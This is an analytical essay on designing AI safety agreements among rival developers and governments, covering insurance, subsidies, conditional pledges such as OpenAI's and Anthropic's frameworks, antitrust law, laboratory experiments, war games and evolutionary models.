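Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers would make AI much safer, even for many smaller risks. They base this on cyber insurance, where insurers had little data because companies kept most attacks secret, and attackers changed their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who then doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers mostly assessed customers with questionnaires and set premiums by revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount. They also supplied lawyers who sometimes preferred not to record which safeguards had failed. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to help companies limit their liability without reducing the danger much.

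Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, agrees that the market won't solve the problem by default. He wants a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, ideally through a mutual insurer, which they would own together. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it didn't fund the article.

A mutual insurer owned by AI developers could encourage safety even if it priced the risk badly, because its members would pay for one another's accidents and so have a reason to inspect each other. But a handful of developers couldn't spread a catastrophic loss very far. A government guarantee could cover losses above some limit, though developers would then have little reason to prevent harm beyond it.

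### When cheaper safety buys more speed

Making safety cheaper always lowers the cost of a fixed rule. Without a rule, a developer may use the improvement to go faster.

Suppose a developer gains 4 for each unit of speed, *v*, and would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which has a probability of *v*² per cent. Its expected payoff is 4*v* − *v*², which is highest at a speed of 2, where the risk of catastrophe is 4 per cent. If a new technique halves the risk at every speed, the expected payoff becomes 4*v* − *v*²/2, and the developer's best speed rises to 4. The developer is then better off, but the risk to everyone else has doubled to 8 per cent.

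If an agreement had held the developer's speed at 2, the same technique would have cut the risk to 2 per cent. The size of the effect depends on how much the developer gains from extra speed. A developer short of chips or data would speed up less, so the risk might fall even without an agreement.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study a related problem with cheaper computing power, which developers can use for either safety or performance. In their model, the odds that a developer avoids disaster are

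*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ), where *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β.

*X*ₛ and *X*ₚ are the computing power used for safety and performance, and *p* is performance. *A* and *B* measure how productive each use is, and α and β measure how well each scales. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). When α and β are both 0.5, the odds improve by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5 but worsen by 16 per cent if θ is 1.5. Among identical developers, cheaper computing power makes the outcome safer only if θ is below α/β. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so a planner can't assume that a general subsidy for computing power will improve safety.

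### When helping one developer makes its rivals more reckless

A subsidy to one developer also changes what its rivals do. Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the stronger developer can widen its lead and push the weaker one to cut corners, while subsidising the weaker developer can narrow the gap and intensify the race. Which effect matters more depends partly on θ. When safety gets much harder as performance improves, subsidising the stronger developer is safer than subsidising the weaker one, but in one of their examples, giving no subsidy is safer still.

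A very large subsidy to one developer can work where a small one fails, because a developer whose rivals have almost no chance of winning can concentrate on safety. This assumes that winning is worth a fixed amount, however good the winning system is. A developer that always wanted a better system would still have some incentive to go faster. The rivals would also have strong reason to oppose the subsidy.

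Subsidising the most careful developer works reliably only in some cases. If only the winner's system can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, subsidising that developer is better than subsidising the rival. If their beliefs are fairly close, it can be worse. When the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one, because the more worried one will compromise less on safety anyway. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically for many combinations of parameter values but didn't prove them in general.

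Attaching conditions to the money avoids much of the trouble. Jensen's summary of later work with Trager and Emery-Xu, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compares three policies:

- subsidies that developers can spend only on safety research
- subsidies on all spending for developers whose plans an auditor certifies as safe enough
- penalties for developers that fail the same test

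Subsidies that can only be spent on safety do better than a general subsidy for computing power, and certification and penalties can achieve much more still for the same money. Under certification, an auditor judges how safe a developer will be after it receives the subsidy, so a careful company can't qualify on its past record and then use the money to race. Developers may even prefer severe penalties if their rivals wouldn't act safely without them.

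### Sharing knowledge with those who comply

In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager consider an arrangement in which a laggard stops its research and the leader rewards it with knowledge. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on.

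Suppose a discovery brings the leader 10 in each period if it keeps the discovery to itself, and brings the leader and the laggard 5 each if it shares. Sharing halves the leader's gain, but the leader is then certain to reach the most powerful technology first and no longer faces accidents caused by the laggard's research. The laggard gets useful technology without paying to develop it.

Shared knowledge would be a better reward than cash because it keeps the laggard close enough to the leader for its threat to race to remain credible. If the leader paid a lump sum, the laggard could take it and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would eventually be so far ahead that the laggard could no longer threaten to race, and the leader would stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal.

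Whether a leader and a laggard can reach a deal depends partly on the size of the gap between them. A laggard that is very close behind may prefer to race because it has a good chance of winning, and a leader that is very far ahead may see no need to share. When ordinary AI advances are valuable and the prize for winning is large, a deal may be possible only if the gap falls between these extremes.

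The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offered civilian technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. Around 40 countries could build such weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager attribute this restraint partly to the treaty and partly to other causes, such as protection by nuclear-armed allies. They also acknowledge the worry that civilian help spread knowledge useful for weapons.

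AI would make that problem harder, because the same AI system can design a medicine or help with an attack. In the model, knowledge the leader has already tested is assumed to be safe in the laggard's hands. The gap between them also stays constant, while a real transfer might help the laggard catch up and leave less time to respond if it broke the agreement. The leader could reduce these dangers by offering safety techniques, older systems, or supervised access to a system it keeps on its own computers. A laggard would find supervised access less valuable, partly because it would lose everything if the leader cut it off.

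In Gan's model of three racing companies, publishing every capability finding immediately slows the race to the coordinated pace, because no company can get ahead. Real publication is slower and less complete. It also helps actors who have accepted no limits, whereas sharing only with those who comply preserves the reward for joining.

### Paying a leader to give up its lead

In the earlier example from Aarne and Petrie's work, an equal agreement is worth 1 to each state. A concession of 0.08 is enough for the leader to join but not enough for it to comply, because joining and then cheating is worth about 1.22. Racing is worth 0.27 to the laggard.

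Suppose the laggard can withdraw its concession, *x*, if it catches the leader cheating, and that this is the only punishment. With a chance *p* of catching it, the leader complies if

1 + *x* ≥ 1.22 + (1 − *p*)*x*, or *p* × *x* ≥ 0.22.

If *p* is 50 per cent, the concession must be worth about 0.44, more than five times the price of joining. The laggard could accept that, because it would still have 0.56. If *p* is 25 per cent, the concession must be 0.88, which would leave the laggard worse off than racing would. Raising *p* through better detection therefore reduces the side payment needed.

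### One budget, spent on rewards or detection

The earlier example of fines can show how a government might divide a limited budget. As before, cheating gains 0.35 and costs 0.10 to hide, while following the rules costs 0.20. The penalty still falls on 50 per cent of cheats and 6 per cent of honest members. This time, membership is worth only 0.20, and the law caps the penalty at 0.8.

The government has 0.12 to spend on this developer. Assume every 0.01 spent on inspections raises the chance of punishing a cheat by two percentage points without causing more mistakes. The table shows how much better honest membership is than each alternative.

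| Use of the budget | Compared with staying out | Compared with cheating | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | −0.10 | Joins and cheats |
| Grant to every member | 0.07 | −0.10 | Joins and cheats |
| Bonus for members that escape a penalty | 0.06 | −0.05 | Joins and cheats |
| Paying for required safety work | 0.07 | 0.02 | Complies |
| Inspections | −0.05 | 0.09 | Stays out |
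| Half on safety work, half on inspections | 0.01 | 0.06 | Complies |

Inspections alone stop the cheating by driving the developer out of the agreement. Subsidising safety work does better, but the developer would again gain from cheating if it could divert more than about 18 per cent of the subsidy to other uses. With the budget split equally between inspections and the subsidy, the developer would comply even if cheating let it divert almost all of the subsidy.

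In this example, spending 0.01 on inspections reduces the appeal of cheating by 0.016, while spending the same amount on safety work reduces it by at most 0.01. The government should therefore spend just enough on safety work to make joining worthwhile (0.048 plus a margin for error) and put the rest into inspections. Safety work would be the better use of the remaining money if inspections cost more than 1.6 times as much as assumed and cheaters couldn't divert the subsidy.

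## Deciding who must join and what each promise depends on

What a developer gains by joining an agreement depends on who else has joined. A planner therefore has to decide which actors the agreement needs and what should happen if some refuse.

### Why stable agreements are often small

Economists call a coalition stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to slow down. Each one that slows down gives every developer, including itself, a safety benefit worth 1, but loses 2.5 by doing so. If all five slow down, each gets 5 − 2.5 = 2.5.

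That coalition isn't stable, because a developer that left would still benefit from the other four's restraint and would get 4. A coalition of four is unstable for the same reason, but a coalition of three is stable. Its members get only 0.5 each, yet if one left, the other two would each lose 2.5 by continuing their restraint and gain only 2. They would stop too, and the developer that left would get nothing. The two outsiders get 3 each without restraining themselves, and either would get only 1.5 by joining.

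| Cost of slowing down | Total gain if all five slow down | Size of the stable coalition | Total gain it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17.5 | 2 | 7.0 |
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 3.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 6.0 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

In Barrett's 1994 models of environmental treaties, a self-enforcing treaty could attract many countries only when they would gain little from full cooperation. When they would gain a lot, the treaty stayed small or achieved little. Countries have less reason to join when restraint requires little sacrifice, because a small group will continue without them and they can leave the work to it.

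Later economists have shown that the result depends on how costs and benefits rise with effort, and that some plausible assumptions allow large coalitions with large gains. The example may also be too optimistic about AI agreements, because an outsider in it gains only the safety that others provide. A developer that keeps racing while four rivals slow down might also win the race.

### Pledges that bind only when enough have signed

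A conditional commitment is a promise that binds only if a stated condition holds, such as rivals doing the same. Many treaties include one, called a minimum-participation clause, that keeps the treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined. Suppose each of the five developers loses 2.5 by slowing down, and each can sign a pledge to slow down that binds only when a set number have signed.

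| Signatures required | Developers that sign | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | No outsiders |

If the pledges take effect only when all five developers sign, nobody can free-ride, because one refusal releases the other four. If four signatures are enough, one developer can stay out and do better than those who sign, so several may hold back in the hope of being that one.

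Nobody signing is also an equilibrium for every threshold in the table, because a developer that signs alone doesn't make any pledge bind and so gains nothing. When all five signatures are required, signing doesn't bind a developer until everyone has signed, but it might still annoy investors or reveal the developer's plans. If that lowers its payoff by 0.1, a developer needs at least a 4 per cent chance that all four others will sign to make signing worthwhile. If the others decide independently, each must be about 45 per cent likely to sign. A trusted third party could reduce the problem by collecting signatures privately and publishing them only once there were enough.

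Requiring every signature also gives each developer a veto. A developer that gives up 6 by slowing down would never sign, so the agreement would never start. The last developer to sign may also doubt that the others will do nothing without it. If four have signed, they could still gain 1.5 each by slowing down without the fifth, which would then get 4 instead of the 2.5 it would get by signing. The fifth therefore has a reason to wait and see whether the others lower the threshold.

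The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including rich countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of all rich countries' 1990 emissions. After the United States refused to ratify it in 2001, the protocol couldn't take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization. This requirement eventually brought in enough members, but it gave Russia a strong bargaining position. It also did nothing to make members comply, as Canada's record shows.

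### Making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined a minimum-participation clause with trade measures. It could take effect only after ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. Members then had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members, and later stop selling to them. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers as others joined.

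In 1990, members also created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined soon afterwards. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals it controls.

It's hard to say how much of this success came from the trade measures, because only a few companies made most of the chemicals and substitutes arrived fairly quickly. The US government also estimated that cutting the chemicals would benefit the United States even if no other country cut them, so the most important member didn't face a prisoner's dilemma.

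Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, tested a similar remedy on a problem where free-riding is much more tempting. Members of the proposed club would all adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He modeled 15 regions covering the world, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions made minimal cuts in emissions. *A Climate Club Approach to International Agreements* (2015) quotes his finding that a fairly low tariff would bring high participation for carbon prices up to $50 a ton.

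Nobody has built such a club, and the simulations leave out retaliation by countries that resent the tariffs. Still, the limit at $50 suggests that a modest penalty is enough only when the obligation is also modest, and that a more demanding club would need a harsher penalty.

In the five-developer example, suppose each club member can impose a loss of 0.6 on every outsider. Once three developers have joined, a fourth gets 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 by staying out and 1.5 by joining, so it joins. The fifth then has even more reason to join, because it would get 2.5 inside and 1.6 outside. Without the penalty, neither would have joined a coalition of three. The planner still has to bring in the first three, and can use a minimum-participation clause to do so.

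Some of this carries over to AI. Advanced chips depend on a few suppliers in allied countries, so governments that joined an agreement could deny outsiders those chips. They could also bar outsiders from selling AI services in their markets. Developers earn much of their revenue abroad, so losing those markets could hurt them badly.

Other features carry over less well. A country that kept making ozone-damaging chemicals gained a little business, but a country that stays outside an AI agreement may hope for a decisive lead, which no tariff would outweigh. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so threatening to withhold them adds little pressure. Offering to relax the restrictions if China joined and complied would be a stronger incentive, but Amodei wants to keep them, which would rule out that bargain.

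Members must also be willing to carry out the threat. A tariff brings in revenue, while a chip ban costs the chipmakers sales. Members would be more likely to enforce a ban if the agreement compensated whoever lost most from it.

### Which developers can be left out?

An article on the economic policy site VoxEU recommends negotiating climate treaties with only the twenty or so largest emitters instead of every UN member. It argues that emissions would fall even if the talks produced two or three competing treaties. Frontier AI development is more concentrated than emissions, so an agreement could leave out most of the world's AI companies at first without losing much of its effect.

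How long a slowdown could last depends on how quickly outsiders catch up. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts the gap between leading US companies at a few months and the gap between US and Chinese models at six to twelve months. Suppose US and Chinese developers had been advancing at the same speed, and then all the US developers slowed to half that speed while the Chinese developers did not slow down. A six-month gap would close in a year, and a twelve-month gap in two years. If Chinese developers were only four months behind, as Epoch AI's estimate for freely downloadable models suggests, they would catch up in eight months.

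These times are rough estimates, and probably too short if Chinese developers rely on copying American models. But they suggest US companies could start an agreement without China and still have some time to bring it in. The agreement should specify what happens if China hasn't joined by the time the gap has, say, halved. Otherwise each US developer has to guess when the others will abandon it.

### OpenAI's provision for careless rivals

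Two leading developers have made some of their safety promises depend on what their rivals do. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025), OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy itself, gives the reason. A rival's release could greatly increase the risk of severe harm in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. The company would first have to rigorously confirm what the rival had done. It could then adjust its safeguards only if:

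- it judged that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledged the change
- it kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shared information to validate that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism. One concern is that the least careful developer can lead the others to weaken their safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 out of 100 and a rival releases a system with safeguards rated 40, OpenAI must stay above 40 but may drop well below 80. Other developers with similar provisions could do the same. The requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully should limit the drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that requirement.

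OpenAI's provision is unlikely to restrain rivals, because a developer careless enough to trigger it probably doesn't care much about OpenAI's safeguards. It mainly limits how much business OpenAI would lose by being more careful than a rival. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the whole policy, so the provision may change.

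### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its original policy, from September 2023, Anthropic made a promise that didn't depend on anyone else. It committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic removed that promise on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research. The policy says this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

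In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And one company alone might not be able to provide some of the safeguards that future models would need. A RAND report, for example, had concluded that protecting models from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably take help from national security agencies.

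The new policy replaces the pledge with commitments that depend on Anthropic's competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their safety |
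| A competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these requires Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with even one careless competitor. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which may also be when the world would most want somebody to slow down.

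In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word, and that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. He also asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic says it can't make.

In a prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional pledge to pause gives rivals no reason to pause too, but a conditional pledge can, because their restraint would lead Anthropic to hold back as well. But dropping the old promise made Anthropic's new ones less believable. Anthropic can rewrite those too, and its list of policy versions shows three more revisions by the end of May 2026. A company that wants rivals to rely on its conditional promise could put it in a contract or require an outside body's consent to weaken it.

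### Disputes over whether the condition has been met

A conditional promise shifts the argument from whether a developer should slow down to whether its rivals have done enough. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies and will have to use its judgement. Suppose it has four close competitors, all of them careful, and an independent 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each. It would have strong evidence about all four only 41 per cent of the time. Otherwise, its promise to match them wouldn't bind, even though all four had been careful.

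False alarms can end promises that should still bind. If each of four rivals has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly appearing to break the rules in any three months, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 per cent over three months and 56 per cent over a year. A developer that wants to abandon its promise can then cite the alarm, even if it doubts that the violation was real.

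Technical conditions can be just as hard to settle. In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate as their models pass successive capability thresholds. It highlighted perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, a Turkish news article, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies. The measure also misses gains from techniques such as having a model reason step by step before answering.

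A conditional pledge should name who decides whether its condition has been met, what evidence counts and when the decision is due. The judge shouldn't be a company that would profit from either answer. The pledge also needs a default for when the evidence is unclear. If the pledge lapses, rivals can escape by keeping secrets, but if it continues, a developer may be stuck complying while others cheat. A reasonable compromise is to keep the pledge in force for a short fixed period while evaluators investigate.

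### When moving first helps

A developer can also slow down before its rivals promise anything. Anthropic did this when it delayed its next model's pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of development, from November 2026 to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company will wait 14 days before using newly trained AI to research future models. Amodei said no safety incident prompted the delay.

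In a trust dilemma, a first move such as delaying a model can help by changing what rivals believe, but it is a useful signal only if a developer that meant to race would be reluctant to copy it. In the dilemma between A and B, B complies if it thinks A is more than 50 per cent likely to comply. Suppose B starts at 40 per cent. A would delay a model 90 per cent of the time if it sincerely intended to comply, and 30 per cent of the time, for the publicity, if it secretly intended to race. After seeing a delay, B should raise its estimate to 67 per cent and comply. But if delaying required so little sacrifice that a racer would do it 80 per cent of the time, B should raise its estimate only to 43 per cent and keep racing.

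By this standard, Anthropic's delay is a moderately good signal. Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead that may last only a few months. But UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued and will make up some of the lost time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. If investors reward delays, a company that intends to race has more reason to announce one too. The jump would also be good news for pacing, since it suggests that slowing down may cost companies less than they fear. However, one day's share price is weak evidence for either conclusion.

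A leader that slows down first can also calm a rival that is racing out of fear, because the rival can then slow down with less risk of falling hopelessly behind. This works best if the rival can see the slowdown and would rather hold back than win.

The first mover may also make a practice easier or more normal for others. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that such frameworks informed laws in California, New York and the EU. It also says the federal government made little progress on safety. The practices that spread were mostly policies and reports, and rivals have much less reason to copy a costly pause.

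Amodei argues that a company has more influence in moving others towards better practices if it leads, though he acknowledges that leading also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that a leader persuades rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices, and that a company can set a good example from second place.

In a true prisoner's dilemma, a developer that slows down first mostly falls behind, and it may lose the revenue and influence it needs to support a later agreement. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that talk of pacing has already unsettled some customers. A developer that doesn't know which kind of race it is in can limit its loss by taking a small, visible step and announcing what rivals must do, and by when, for it to go further.

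### Antitrust law

A promise to slow down if rivals do the same may be good strategy and still be illegal. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output. Courts handle restraints in two ways:

- **Automatic illegality.** If the companies' agreement does nothing except restrict output, it is illegal whatever its effects, and a safety justification is unlikely to save it.
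- **Weighing benefits and harms.** If the restraint is part of a legitimate joint project, the court compares what it does for competition with the damage it does.

An agreement's wording and structure therefore matter. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to slow development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would view the research promise much more favorably, but that promise would do much less to stop a race.

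In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition. A society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against one another on price, and it argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court ruled against the society because it wouldn't accept an argument that competition itself was unreasonable.

Even separate public pledges carry some antitrust risk. In 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts. The agency had accused the company of using a call with investors to invite its only real rival to end a price war. A chief executive should get legal advice before publicly offering to slow down if competitors do.

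Lawyers disagree about how serious the obstacle is. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and favour competition. In the same article, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says the companies hurt their case by talking about a slowdown when they could have proposed joint safety procedures, with slower releases as a side effect.

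The government has given companies little guidance on working with competitors. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on such collaboration in December 2024 and had not replaced them by mid-2026. A 2014 policy statement says companies can share technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the statement doesn't settle whether they can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

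Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks people should be deeply suspicious of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, because the two together could protect the leaders from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also objects to letting a few companies write the rules under a waiver (both quoted in The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

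OpenAI's chief lobbyist says the companies don't need a waiver to talk about safety. They probably don't need one to share test methods and warnings about attacks, but they may need one to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI.

Ferguson's worry is reasonable, since a coalition that can slow its members can also divide the market among them. An exemption could reduce that danger by covering only named safety measures, expiring unless Congress renewed it, and banning any discussion of prices or customers. It could also give smaller developers a right to object and require a government official to approve each agreement.

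Companies can reduce the antitrust risk without an exemption by asking the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance, and the head of its antitrust division has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. Congress could also avoid the problem by setting the pace of development in law. Each company would then be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals, and an American developer couldn't free-ride by refusing to sign.

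## Trying a design out before relying on it

A plan can meet every condition on paper and still fail because its designer misjudged an actor's payoffs or overlooked a way to cheat. Before anyone adopts the plan, a planner can look for such mistakes by running laboratory experiments, war games and simulations, and by asking critics to attack the draft. These methods can't prove that a government will comply, but finding a mistake with them does much less harm than finding it when a treaty fails.

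### Experiments with a shared loss

Economists often test incentives by paying volunteers according to how they play a game. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students in groups of six and gave each €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If it didn't, they risked losing all of it.

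| Chance of losing everything if the group misses €120 | Groups that reached €120 | Each student's expected money if all pay a fair share | If nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

The failures in the bottom two rows make sense, since students had little or nothing to gain by reaching the target. In the top row, half the groups narrowly missed the target even though everyone was far better off if the group succeeded, which shows that an agreement can fail even when it is an equilibrium that every member prefers.

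The students in that experiment couldn't tell one another their plans. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students could propose a group target and make non-binding pledges before they played. They played in groups of ten, and each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each for a common pool. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each member lost about €15.

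When students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups reached it, including all ten that knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. When they knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, 16 of 20 groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other four had at least an 80 per cent chance of it. When the loss was known but the threshold was uncertain, groups on average proposed 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77.

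If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each additional chip in that range cuts the chance of a €15 loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the €0.05 payment, an expensive chip is worth €0.20 to the student who pays €1 for it, although it is worth €2 to the group. Each chip reduces the risk more when the range is narrower, but an expensive chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the range is no wider than 15.8 chips.

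Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested that prediction.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 |

The top and bottom rows match the 2012 results so closely that they may come from the same groups, so a planner shouldn't count them as a replication.

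Nobody can say within 5 per cent how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it. An agreement that relies only on fear of reaching that point could therefore collapse as these groups did. Negotiators can instead set a limit themselves, such as a cap on computing power, and penalise anyone who exceeds it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement for climate treaties.

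But the width of 15.8 chips depends on the size of the loss. By the same formula, a loss of €150 would widen it to 158 chips, and full cooperation would be an equilibrium even with a threshold between 100 and 200. Governments that thought an AI catastrophe would be far worse than restraint might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty. The experiment also had no equivalent of a leader who doubts that there is any danger, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was enough to justify contributing a fair share of 15 chips, at a net cost of €5.25.

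Better information may help if it arrives partway through. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six, with $40 each. When players knew the threshold for their group's total contributions was $120, 90 per cent of groups reached it. When they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, 30 per cent of groups contributed $120. Some groups learned halfway through that the threshold was between $108 and $132, and 70 per cent of those contributed $120. With only ten groups in each version, the rise from 30 to 70 per cent could be due to chance. Among groups given a vaguer warning, that the threshold was between $84 and $156, only 40 per cent contributed $120.

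These games have no prize for finishing first. Experiments framed as AI races seem to be rare, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports one, whose payoffs were discussed earlier. Its main result, given in the title, fits the models in which the side that is behind races while the leader would rather pause.

Experiments are good for testing whether people understand a rule and respond to it as theory predicts. They can't show what a president would do when a country's security is at stake, because a student risking €40 doesn't have to satisfy voters, generals or investors.

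### War games

War games put experienced people in more realistic roles. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years reported that players often made international agreements, which often proved fragile.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. After the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. This matters for a planner who wants to deny chips to countries outside an agreement, because a target can respond to a penalty in ways that a payoff table leaves out. But the moderator supplied those odds, so the session is a reason to consider the possibility of an invasion but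 little evidence of how likely one is.

The research institute RAND ran exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This supports race models' emphasis on the winner's advantage. It is also a reason to ask players what they believe about that advantage before the game starts, because an organiser may otherwise attribute a result to the terms of an agreement when it came from the players' beliefs.

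*Infinite Potential*, a later RAND report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), describes ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior officials, about the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. The sessions didn't test cooperation between rivals, so they are more useful for planning a response to a disaster than for judging whether two countries would keep an agreement to pause.

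War games are better at revealing moves that nobody had thought of than at forecasting how likely cooperation is. The share of games that end in cooperation depends on the organisers, who choose how dangerous AI is, what each team knows and what its leaders want. In one exercise, the American government led an international pause, but it was much more worried about AI than one player expected the real government to be. Such a game is a good way to find out what a government that worried could achieve, but it doesn't make one more likely.

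### Simulated developers that copy success

Evolutionary models replace people with simple computer programs. Each simulated developer follows a strategy, earns a payoff from interacting with the others, and sometimes copies the strategy of a developer that is doing better, so successful strategies spread.

In the trust dilemma between A and B, complying was the better choice when the other side was more than 50 per cent likely to comply. When many simulated developers play that game, compliance therefore spreads if more than half comply at the start and dies out if fewer do. A planner can use a model like this to estimate how many early members an agreement needs.

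The computer scientist The Anh Han and his co-authors have applied the method to AI races. In one of their models, developers can either pledge to work safely and face penalties if they break the pledge, or make no pledge and work as they like. This does better than punishing all risky development, because that also suppresses fast work whose benefits outweigh its dangers. But somebody still has to impose the penalties, which is hard to arrange between rival governments.

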